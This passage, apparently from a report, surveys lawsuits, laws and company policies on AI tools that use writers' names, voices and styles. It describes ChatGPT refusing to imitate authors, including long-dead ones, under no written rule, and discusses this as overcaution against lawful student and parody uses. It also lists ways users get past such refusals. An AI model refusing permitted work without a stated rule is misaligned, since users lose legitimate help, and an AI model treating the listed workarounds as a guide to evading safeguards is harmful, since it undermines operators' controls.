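The best-known case about generated writing advice concerns Expert Review, which Grammarly added to its paid service in August 2025. Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes how it worked. A subscriber paying $12 a month uploaded a piece of writing, and the software displayed the message "finding experts to review your piece". It might then show "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a short description of her career. Comments such as "Sharpen the opening" or "Lead with personal stake" appeared beside passages under an expert's name. Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as "inspired" by the expert, and a button inserted an example into the text.

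The tool named dead scholars such as John Dewey. It also named living people whom Grammarly hadn't asked, including Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and Julie Brill, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission.

Angwin has reported on technology and privacy for 25 years. She learned about the tool from a 9 March 2026 article by the journalist Casey Newton, whose name it had also used. Two days later she sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in a federal court in New York. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name the tool used without consent, which she believes is at least hundreds of people. Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologised. He also announced that the company would disable Expert Review and "reimagine" it to give experts more control, according to ClaimDepot's *Grammarly class action claims AI feature used journalists'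 names without consent*. Expert Review had been running for about seven months by then.

Angwin makes four claims:

- **California's judge-made right of publicity.** She must show that Superhuman used her identity to its advantage, without her consent, and injured her by doing so.
- **Section 3344 of California's Civil Code.** This covers anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products, or to advertise or sell products or services, without prior consent.
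- **Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law.** These cover the use of a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice "for advertising purposes, or for the purposes of trade" without written consent. A court can order the company to stop and award damages, and a jury can add a further sum if the company acted knowingly.
- **Unjust enrichment.** This is a request that Superhuman hand over money it would be unfair to keep.

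Angwin lives in New York, but she says California law also applies because Superhuman built and ran the tool mainly from its headquarters there. California's statute sets minimum damages of $750 per person. If 300 people received the minimum, the total would be $225,000, compared with the $700 million a year that Grammarly says it earns. A claim to the profits from Expert Review could be worth much more, but Angwin would have to work out how much of the company's revenue came from that feature.

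The lawsuit concerns the use of names rather than the imitation of style. "Sharpen the opening" sounds no more like Angwin than like any other editor, and if Superhuman had shown the same comments under the heading "Investigative journalist", she would have had little to sue over. Her complaint doesn't depend on the advice being bad, and at one point describes the feedback as "helpful". She objects that Grammarly inferred from her published work what she would advise, when she may disagree with the result, and that a user who got a bad grade after following a comment might blame her. Both points resemble the argument about attributing to people things they never said, but the publicity claims would survive even if she agreed with every suggestion.

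Superhuman could argue that "inspired by" is an honest description, though that better answers a claim of false endorsement, which Angwin hasn't made, than the claims she has made. It could also argue that free speech protects its right to mention writers whose published ideas it applies. A textbook can discuss Angwin's methods by name without asking her, but Expert Review placed her name beside comments on documents she had never read, which is hard to describe as reporting her ideas. A more technical defence is that a name inside a tool's output isn't there to advertise or sell anything, but Angwin would reply that subscribers were paying for the names.

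No court seems to have published a ruling on her claims by early December 2026. The lawyer Nicholas Schneider warns in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (2026) that similar claims could reach any business that uses AI in its marketing, customer service or operations. Petrie's newspaper could face such claims even if it had bought the software from another company.

### The radio host and the podcast machine

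Most of the court decisions so far concern spoken or sung voices. David Greene, a former host of National Public Radio's *Morning Edition*, sued Google in a California state court in January 2026. Google's NotebookLM turns a user's documents into a podcast with two artificial hosts, and Greene says the default male host sounds like him. Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice* reports that Google says it built the voice from a paid actor's recordings. Greene's complaint cites an analysis that gave 53 to 60% confidence that Google had trained the voice on his recordings. That is weak evidence, but he also argues that Google deliberately made the host sound like him, whatever technique it used. The rule in Midler doesn't help him if the likeness is a coincidence.

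Google moved the case to federal court. It argued that Greene's complaint was about the copying of his broadcasts, and that federal copyright law therefore replaced (preempted) his state claims. In July, Breyer sent the case back to state court, reasoning that Greene's claims concerned what NotebookLM produced rather than what Google had copied to build it. A recording can contain a particular performance but not the whole of someone's voice, so the voice itself falls outside copyright's subject matter. In October a state judge overruled Google's demurrer (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). A demurrer is a request to end a case on the ground that the law offers no remedy even if the alleged facts are true, so Greene still has to prove the facts he alleged.

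Breyer's reasoning helps Petrie less than it might seem to. He notes that, for the purpose of preemption, copyright's subject matter also includes "elements of expression which themselves cannot be protected". A spoken voice exists apart from any recording, but we know a writer's style only from texts, which copyright covers. A company could therefore argue that prose style is one of those unprotected elements, and that Congress left it free for everyone to use. This argument would be much weaker against a claim over her name.

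### Clones of two voice actors

In Lehrman v. Lovo, voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, a company that sells AI voice-overs. They say clients commissioned recordings from them in 2019 and 2020 for research or internal use, and that Lovo then sold clones of their voices under invented names. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let their contract and right of publicity claims go ahead but dismissed their federal trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025).

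New York's statute includes the word "voice", and the judge accepted that it could cover a clone. Copyright in a sound recording, however, doesn't stop someone from making a new recording that sounds similar. The trademark claims failed largely because Lovo's customers were buying the voices as a product, not relying on them as a sign of who had made or approved it. Petrie's name in the title, by contrast, identifies whose judgement subscribers are supposedly getting, so she has a better claim for false endorsement than two actors whose names Lovo never used.

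### Names typed into a music generator

The dispute with the most direct consequences for chatbots concerns Suno, a service that generates songs from written prompts. In August 2026, the songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians sued Suno in a federal court in Massachusetts. Isbell, Lowery and colleagues' *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that Suno built its model so that a musician's name works as a "retrieval key". In one example, someone typed only "Guy Forsyth", and Suno returned an energetic blues song called "Guy Forsyth", a description of its "swampy mid-tempo shuffle" and a picture of a smoky room. The musicians don't allege that any output copies a recording. They argue that because the user supplied only a name, anything recognisable in the result must come from Suno's design.

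Suno asked the judge to dismiss the case on 3 November. Klein's (2026) *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* reports that the company compared a prompt to a producer's request that a band give "more of a Jason Isbell vibe". Suno said that its software converts names into general tags, so that "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". It also argued that Congress had chosen to leave artistic style unprotected, and that publicity claims would create a "shadow state law IP regime". The musicians reply that users can get past the filter by putting spaces between the letters of a name. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*, they also point to tutorials by Suno's paid marketers on how to do so.

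On 24 November the musicians filed an amended complaint that added 16 plaintiffs, including the Chicks. It also covers Suno's newest model, which the company says it trained only on licensed music. The musicians reply that a record label's licence doesn't include an artist's identity, according to *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026). If they are right, owning the copyright in a columnist's work doesn't give a newspaper the right to sell new advice under her name.

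Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion the next day "in light of the amended complaint", without ruling that the musicians' theory is sound. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) explains that the motion had challenged a complaint that no longer existed, so Suno can make the same arguments against the new one. As of September, according to FindLaw, no court had decided whether such state laws apply to AI training and generated music.

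Elvis Presley's rights holders sued Suno separately in California on 6 November. They combine a copyright claim with one under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, and their exhibits contain nearly 50 recorded examples. Henderson (2026) writes in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* that they want damages, an order against further infringement and the destruction of unauthorised copies. Suno replied that it does "not allow prompts for specific artists' names". That is hard to reconcile with its explanation in the Isbell case of what happens to a name after a user types one. The case is too new for a ruling on the merits.

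Text generators accept names in the same way. If a user asks a chatbot for "a column on pensions by Joan Petrie", the chatbot's owner can say, as Suno does, that the user chose the name. Petrie could answer that the owner built and sold a system that responds to it. A ruling for the musicians on this point would help her, even though her case concerns text, not sound. But she would still have to show that the owner profits from her name in particular, which is difficult when the system responds to millions of names. This is much easier to show when a company lists her name in a menu or uses it in an advert.

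### What counts as a voice in the newer laws

Legislators have responded to AI imitations mainly by protecting faces and sounds. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a voice only as a sound that people can readily attribute to a particular individual. The Act applies to human imitations as well as AI ones. Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash’s Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025) reports that the estate sued Coca-Cola under the Act over an advert with a tribute singer. Petrie could use the Act if a company put her name on a product in Tennessee, but state law already allowed such a claim before 2024.

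The musicians suing Suno also rely on Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act, which regulates fingerprints, face scans and voiceprints. Writers can't make the same claim about their writing, because the Act expressly excludes "writing samples" from its definition of biometric identifiers.

The NO FAKES bill would create a nationwide US right over digital replicas. Members of Congress reintroduced it in April 2025, and it doesn't appear to have become law. Under the bill, a replica must be a highly realistic, computer-generated representation of someone's voice or visual likeness in a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission. An email that imitates Petrie's writing exactly would fall outside that definition. In a 2024 report on digital replicas, the US Copyright Office recommended a federal law against unauthorised replicas but advised against extending it to artistic style.

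Denmark's government published a draft law in 2025 and planned for it to take effect in March 2026. The draft would let people object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their physical characteristics, such as their face or spoken voice, with exceptions for satire and parody. Prose isn't a physical characteristic, so this right wouldn't cover imitations of a person's writing. A Tokyo court held in September 2026 that publicity rights can protect a person's voice, which it compared to a portrait. The case concerned TikTok videos that used AI clones of an anime actor's spoken voice. The actor lost because the videos were already gone, and the court didn't decide whether they had infringed his rights.

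The European Union's AI Act does cover text, but its aim is to inform readers. Its definition of a "deep fake" includes only images, audio and video. Article 50 contains three other duties that could apply to written imitations:

- Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.
- Companies that supply generators must mark their output, including text, in a way that software can detect.
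- Anyone who publishes machine-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that a machine wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, though the European Commission had proposed giving existing systems longer to add the machine-readable marks. If Petrie's newspaper were in Dublin, its line about software would probably satisfy the duty for chatbots. Her own column wouldn't need a note, because she edits each draft and the paper takes responsibility for it. None of these duties requires her permission, so the paper could obey them all while imitating her against her wishes.

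### Parody, news and criticism

A right to control every use of one's name would let people suppress unwelcome journalism. California's statute therefore exempts uses in news, public affairs, sports broadcasts and political campaigns. New York's courts read their statute narrowly for the same reason, so a newspaper can report on Petrie without her consent, even for profit. A reviewer can also write that a new columnist sounds like Petrie. Suno relies on this ordinary descriptive use of names when it talks about a producer asking for a "vibe". The musicians would say the comparison fails because typing a name into Suno makes it generate the sound that a producer's remark would only describe.

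The leading American case on parody arose from a 1983 spoof advert in *Hustler*, which invented an account by the preacher Jerry Falwell of a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. Small print labelled it a parody. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably have taken the text as fact, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award in 1988. It held that public figures can't recover damages for such a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact and the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

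The Falwell parody was protected partly because it was too outrageous to believe, so a realistic generated "interview" might not be. British law has no general exemption for parody in false attribution cases, and the Evening Standard lost one over its parody of Alan Clark's diaries.

When someone's identity is used commercially, California's courts also consider whether the new work transforms it by adding significant creative expression. A comic that turns two musicians into half-worm villains passes this test, but a T-shirt with an accurate drawing of a celebrity doesn't. Using AI doesn't automatically make a work transformative. Kyland Young, a reality television contestant, sued the maker of Reface, an app that lets users swap their faces with those of celebrities. In 2023 a judge refused to dismiss his case and held that copyright law didn't preempt it (Knowing Machines, *Young v. NeoCortext*).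 The federal appeals court let the case continue the following year (Loeb & Loeb, *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc*, 2024). An advice service that sounds as much like Petrie as possible has the same weakness as the accurate drawing, because its owner wants to imitate Petrie for subscribers rather than comment on her.

### Three versions of the advice service

Petrie's strongest claim against "Advice from Joan Petrie" in New York or California is the right of publicity, because the newspaper uses her name to sell subscriptions without her agreement. The paper would probably look for consent in her contract, since columnists often let publishers use their names and photographs for promotion. A clause about promoting her columns is unlikely to cover advice she never wrote, but a broadly worded one might. The word "from" in the title supports a claim of false endorsement, though the line about software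 weakens it. A survey of subscribers could show which they notice. In Britain, a judge would compare the title with the line below it, as in Clark's case. She would have a defamation claim only if a particular answer damaged her reputation.

Suppose the newspaper drops Petrie's name and calls the service "The Kitchen Table Accountant", but keeps her voice. The answers are still dry and suspicious of banks, quote a father on debt, and end with a chore. New York's statute would no longer help her, because the service doesn't use her name, picture or audible voice. In California she could rely on White v. Samsung and argue that readers still recognise her identity. The father and the chore would help her more than the rhythm of the sentences, since many writers are dry but few combine all these details. She would also have to overcome the argument that copyright law leaves style free for anyone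 to use. If only the sentences resembled hers, she would probably lose. She would have a better chance if the newspaper advertised the service with "You already know whose advice this is", which would be evidence that it was deliberately trading on her identity.

If a humour magazine openly imitates Joan Petrie, printing "What Joan Petrie Would Say to Father Christmas" under another writer's byline, she has almost no claim in any jurisdiction, even if she hates it. A blogger who publishes a pension post "in the style of Joan Petrie" is nearly as safe, unless the blogger uses her name to sell something. The newspaper can't get the same protection for its service just by adding a clearer label. "An unauthorised imitation of Joan Petrie" would answer most complaints about false endorsement and false attribution, but the paper would still be using her name to sell subscriptions, and it would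 be admitting that she hadn't consented.

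## Rules set by AI companies, booksellers and writers' bodies

The law mostly lets people imitate Joan Petrie's prose if they keep her name off the result and deceive nobody. Private companies can be stricter. An AI company can make its chatbot refuse to write like her, and a bookseller can refuse to stock a book that imitates her. In July 2026 OpenAI's ChatGPT began turning down requests to imitate a wide range of authors.

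### ChatGPT and named authors

On 15 July 2026, the research outlet No Latency published an audit of how five chatbots handled requests to write like named authors. The table shows the results as reported by The Next Web and by Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*.

| Chatbot | Response to a named author |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Refused living authors but imitated dead ones |
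| Perplexity | Refused both |
| Claude | Imitated the author, with caveats |
| Microsoft Copilot | Imitated the author, with caveats |
| Gemini | Imitated the author, without caveats |

The audit covered only 35 responses, an average of seven per chatbot, so it could easily have missed inconsistent behaviour. A chatbot that refuses 30% of such requests would comply with four in a row about a quarter of the time.

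Within two weeks ChatGPT had become stricter. By 27 July the technology site Ars Technica found that it also declined to imitate Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway. When someone asked it to write like Stephen King, it said it couldn't write in his "exact style" and offered an original piece with small-town dread instead.

ChatGPT's refusals to imitate authors were mild. Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* (2026) describes a request for an Agatha Christie mystery about a woman whose husband disappears. ChatGPT declined, then wrote something with the qualities Christie is known for, which made the refusal look more like a disclaimer. Hajdari's *Copyright win* reports that ChatGPT also declined to imitate John Steinbeck for the magazine Fast Company, but then wrote an unrequested 750-word story set in the Depression.

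Hajdari adds that early tests suggest such substitutes read flatter than the real authors. A more useful test would compare the substitutes with the imitations ChatGPT used to write, but nobody seems to have done this. Trained writers already preferred human imitators to prompted models by a wide margin, so users may have lost less through ChatGPT's refusal than it seems.

### Where the line falls

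ChatGPT told Engadget that it couldn't closely imitate Christie because her works "are still under copyright". The Next Web took this as a sign that OpenAI now protects any writer whose work is still in copyright, but that doesn't explain the treatment of Dickens, who died in 1870. Some of Christie's early novels are also out of copyright in the United States. When Keverenge asked for the opening of the *Odyssey* in other writers' styles, ChatGPT refused to imitate King but agreed to imitate Christopher Marlowe and William Shakespeare.

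The results were also inconsistent among living writers. SAYS's *You Can No Longer Ask ChatGPT To Write Like Famous Writers* reports that ChatGPT refused to imitate the Malaysian novelist Ahadiat Akashah but imitated three other living Malaysian authors, Ramlee Awang Murshid, A. Samad Said and Hilal Asyraf. All three hold copyright in their work. This looks more like case-by-case decisions by the model than software checking a list of protected names. ChatGPT's stated reason for refusing is weak evidence either way, because a model generates explanations the same way it generates any other text.

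OpenAI gave Ars Technica no explanation, but lawsuits are the most likely reason. The Next Web quotes a complaint against the company that cites ChatGPT's "uncanny ability to generate text similar to" copyrighted work. If a chatbot declines to imitate authors, their lawyers have fewer examples of this to cite.

Differences between the tests could also explain part of the apparent change in July. OpenAI began moving paying customers to a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, while free users stayed on older ones (*Model Release Notes*, 2026), so No Latency and the journalists may have tested different models.

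### An unwritten rule

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its "formal framework for model behavior". In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 version, OpenAI said the document was meant to cover all the reasons its models should refuse a request.

OpenAI's Model Spec does not appear to tell the model to refuse requests to imitate authors. The October 2025 version tells it to respect creators and their intellectual property while trying to be helpful (OpenAI, 2025). The two examples are a request for song lyrics and a request to get around a newspaper's paywall. The Next Web found no rule on imitating authors in the December 2025 version either.

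OpenAI has revised the document twice since the refusals began. Its summary of the August 2026 revision mentions teenagers, false premises and the limits of what the model can do. The October revision reorganised the guidance around five values and changed some default behaviour, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). It also dropped most of the "detailed style guidance", which appears to refer to the style of the model's own answers. Neither summary mentions imitating authors, though the full text may.

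The refusals may not have lasted, because the published tests seem to date from July and August and OpenAI has since put GPT-6 into ChatGPT. Without a written rule, users cannot tell whether a different answer in December reflects a change of policy or an unintended effect of the new model.

An unwritten rule also leaves users unsure of what they may do. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "circumventing our safeguards" and warn that people who do so may lose access. A student who rewords her request until ChatGPT gives her a Hemingway pastiche has broken the rules if the refusal to imitate him is a safeguard, but not if it is only a default.

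### What a refusal can stop

If a user types "Write a column on pensions in the style of Joan Petrie", ChatGPT must recognise that Petrie is an author and that the user wants an imitation rather than, say, a discussion of her work before it can refuse. The Malaysian results suggest that recognition can fail even for established novelists, so a regional columnist may get no protection at all.

If the model does refuse, the user has several other ways to get the column:

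- describe her manner without naming her: dry, suspicious of banks, ending with a chore
- paste in five of her columns with the byline removed and ask for a sixth
- put the same request to a chatbot that complies
- download an open model and tune it on her archive

Hajdari points out that describing an author's style may still work. Pasting in the author's columns should give a closer result than naming the author or describing the style, because the model can copy from the author's own sentences. If the model runs on the user's own computer, no company's refusal applies.

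AI companies could try to identify who wrote an unnamed sample. Claude Fable named the right person for most peer reviews by people it had a lot of information about, so a chatbot might identify Petrie from five columns. But Petrie pastes in the same columns when she drafts, so the company would have to verify each user's identity to help her and refuse the stranger. It would also be identifying the writer of every text that people upload, including unsigned complaints and leaked letters.

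A model would probably not refuse to write the fraudulent email to Petrie's editor. The stranger needs only a short, polite message about a change of bank account, which thousands of people request for honest reasons.

Refusing requests that name an author therefore works mainly against casual imitation. This is still useful, because most people don't try a second time, and a large number of imitations could harm an author even if each took only ten seconds to make. Refusal does little to stop a newspaper or a fraudster with a reason to persist.

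### Students, parodists and critics

The restriction mostly affects people whose use is lawful and harmless. A student who wants a labelled Hemingway pastiche for a class now gets a story with "broad qualities", which is less useful for studying how Hemingway built a sentence. A critic might want three paragraphs of imitation Stephen King to show how they differ from his own writing. Broad qualities are almost useless to a parodist, whose readers have to recognise the target.

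All of them can paste in excerpts instead, though this takes some effort and may break the rule on safeguards. The case for requiring this is weakest with Dickens, because his copyright expired long ago and his family could hardly lose sales because of a homework exercise.

Some users had been using the feature in their regular work. One complained on Reddit that detailed prompts no longer produced exactly the right text, according to The Next Web. An author might see this as evidence of the harm, since the user had apparently been getting text in a named writer's style on demand.

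Claude and Copilot complied and added a caveat. The caveat doesn't hinder a student, but it also doesn't stop anyone from publishing the imitation, since they can delete the caveat first. A chatbot could instead imitate authors freely in short exercises and parodies but decline to produce whole books, which are more likely to compete with the author's own. It would sometimes guess wrong, but it can observe length, unlike the user's intentions.

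### What the companies forbid their users to do

The major AI companies all forbid impersonation in some form in their usage policies. These policies restrict what customers may do with a model, whereas a refusal restricts what the model does. The table compares OpenAI's current policy with 2024 versions of the policies of Anthropic, Google and Meta. Meta's policy applies to Llama, its family of downloadable models.

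| Company | What the policy forbids | What makes it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Impersonation, listed with deceit, fraud and scams | Deception |
| OpenAI | Using someone's likeness in ways that "could confuse authenticity" | Possible confusion and no consent |
| Anthropic | Impersonating real people or organisations to mislead others about the source of content | Deception, and no consent or legal right |
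| Google | Impersonating anyone, living or dead, in order to deceive, without explicit disclosure | Deception, which a clear label avoids |
| Meta | Impersonating someone without consent or legal right, as part of a wider ban on deceiving people | No consent, in a context of deception |

None of these rules is limited to famous people. The stranger's email breaks all of them, even if no model was trained on anything about Petrie. ChatGPT's refusals, by contrast, protect well-known authors from imitations that deceive nobody and do little for a private person.

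The newspaper's service is harder to classify. Because "Advice from Joan Petrie" is labelled, it probably satisfies Google's rules. Under OpenAI's policy, the answer depends on whether prose counts as a "likeness". The term includes a photorealistic image or a voice, which leaves room for other things, but both examples concern how a person looks or sounds. If prose doesn't count, that clause doesn't require the newspaper to ask her permission.

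OpenAI's older *Usage policies* (2023) dealt with such a service more directly, requiring any product that simulated another person to have that person's explicit consent or a clear label reading "simulated" or "parody". The rule exempted chatbots of historical public figures. It clearly applied to text, but it gave Petrie little control because the newspaper could have complied by changing one word in its label.

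All four companies let her use a model to draft in her own voice, but Meta's Llama policy also forbids passing off a model's output as written by a human. Even though she has the right to use her own voice, she might break that rule by filing a column under her byline without disclosing the model's use.

OpenAI says it enforces its policy by monitoring use and accepting reports of misuse, and that it can withdraw access. Before reporting the stranger, Petrie would have to find out which company's model the stranger had used, because OpenAI can't close an account at a rival. Meta can't see what people do with copies of Llama on their own machines.

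### When the customer uploads the texts

Someone who tunes a model on one person's writing uploads a large sample of it to the company running the service. The upload would be a natural time to ask whether that person agreed. OpenAI's *Business terms* instead forbid customers to use the service, or the content they upload, in a way that violates anyone's rights.

Such a clause gives the imitated writer only the protection the law already provides. If the newspaper owned Petrie's columns, it could upload them all without asking her. If she owned them, whether the newspaper had broken the clause would depend on the unsettled question of fair use. OpenAI leaves that risk with the customer.

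OpenAI is much more specific about protecting its own models. Since November its usage policies have forbidden customers to use its models to prepare training data for models meant to replace its own. The rule could affect people who build author-tuned models elsewhere. In the experiment with well-known authors, GPT-4o wrote the description of each passage that the tuned model then learned from. A newspaper that prepared Petrie's columns in the same way and used them to tune a Chinese open model might break the rule, even with Petrie's consent, if OpenAI regarded the result as a substitute for ChatGPT.

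### Booksellers

Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, has asked publishers since September 2023 to declare AI-generated text, images and translations. Text counts as AI-generated if an AI tool created it, even if a person then edited it heavily. Publishers don't have to declare text that a person wrote and used AI only to correct or improve. Amazon introduced the rule shortly after Jane Friedman complained about books falsely sold under her name, and soon limited each account to three new titles a day.

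If Petrie published a collection of columns that she had drafted with a model, she would have to declare them to Amazon, however much she had rewritten them. Her readers might not find out, because Amazon collected the declarations but didn't display them on the book's page.

Amazon's declaration covers whether a machine wrote the book, but not whose voice or name is on it. A stranger could truthfully tick the box and still upload *Joan Petrie's Guide to Debt*. Amazon's general guidelines forbid misleading customers about a book, which should cover a false author, but the company has to notice the deception first. The limit of three titles a day also wouldn't stop someone who needs only one book under a popular name. Asking an established author to confirm each new title under her name would protect her better, though authors who share a name would need a way to tell Amazon so.

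### Platforms for made-up characters

Some companies let users build chatbots with a name, a picture and a personality, and share them publicly. In October 2024 an American father, Drew Crecente, discovered that someone had used Character.AI to make a chatbot with the name and yearbook photograph of his daughter Jennifer Ann, who was murdered in 2006. After the family complained, the company removed the chatbot and said it broke the rules against impersonation. The rule covered a private person, but the company enforced it only because her father happened to find the bot. The name and photograph were enough to distress him, whether or not the bot wrote like her.

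In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's platforms had hosted flirtatious chatbots of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other celebrities without their permission. A Meta employee had made at least three of them. Meta said that its rules forbade direct impersonation but allowed celebrity characters labelled as parody, and it removed about a dozen bots, some of which had no label. Someone could easily add that label to a bot that isn't parody, so "Advice from Joan Petrie (parody)" might stay up after a complaint even though subscribers used it for advice.

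### The Authors Guild

The Authors Guild, the largest professional organisation for writers in the United States, asks for more restraint than the law or most chatbots require. In guidance quoted by The Next Web, it asks writers not to have AI imitate other people's "unique styles, voices, or other distinctive attributes" and warns that doing so could lead to claims of unfair competition and infringement.

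The Guild's warning is cautious as a description of the law, since imitating style alone does not infringe copyright. It makes more sense as professional etiquette, because a novelist who has a model write a thriller in a colleague's voice is competing with that colleague with little effort, and the Guild represents both of them. Read literally, the guidance would also discourage parodists from using a model, so it would be more useful with an exception for parody and labelled exercises.

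The Guild also launched a scheme called Human Authored in January 2025, which lets authors put a mark on books whose text they wrote themselves, apart from minor help such as spelling and grammar checks. Petrie's AI-drafted columns wouldn't qualify even though the voice is hers, while a human writer's close imitation of her would. Like Amazon's declaration, the mark covers how a text was produced but not whose style it imitates, and journals' rules on AI have much the same limit.

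### Models built with the person's agreement

A few companies get the imitated person's consent first. The start-up Delphi builds chatbots from its clients' own writing, podcasts and videos. The clients, often coaches and business authors, pay a subscription and can charge people to talk to their chatbots. Meta has offered Instagram creators a similar service since July 2024. Creators choose which of their posts the software draws on and which topics it should avoid, and they can switch off its replies. The replies carry an AI label.

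These arrangements settle the question of permission that "Advice from Joan Petrie" leaves open, because the person copied is also the customer. She can correct the chatbot, restrict it or stop paying for it. Petrie could also use the topic list to block questions about her father, but that wouldn't make the remaining answers her opinions, and the company would still hold her texts. Before signing, she would need to know whether closing her account deletes the archive and anything the company has trained on it.

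Publishers' licences give a writer money but less control. In November 2024 HarperCollins gave some of its non-fiction authors the option of letting a technology company train a model on their books for three years, for $2,500 a book. Accepting licensed the book as one small part of a general model's training data, but did not permit a chatbot to answer questions in the author's name. Created by Humans, a licensing company that works with the Authors Guild, lets authors choose which kinds of AI use to sell, so an author can let a search tool quote her books but refuse to have a model trained on them.

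A trained model can't drop a book on the day the licence expires, as a search tool can, so the contract has to say whether the company must retire the model or may keep using it without training on the book again. Retirement is a reasonable demand for a model tuned on Petrie alone, but no company is likely to accept it for $2,500 if the model is a general one trained on millions of texts.
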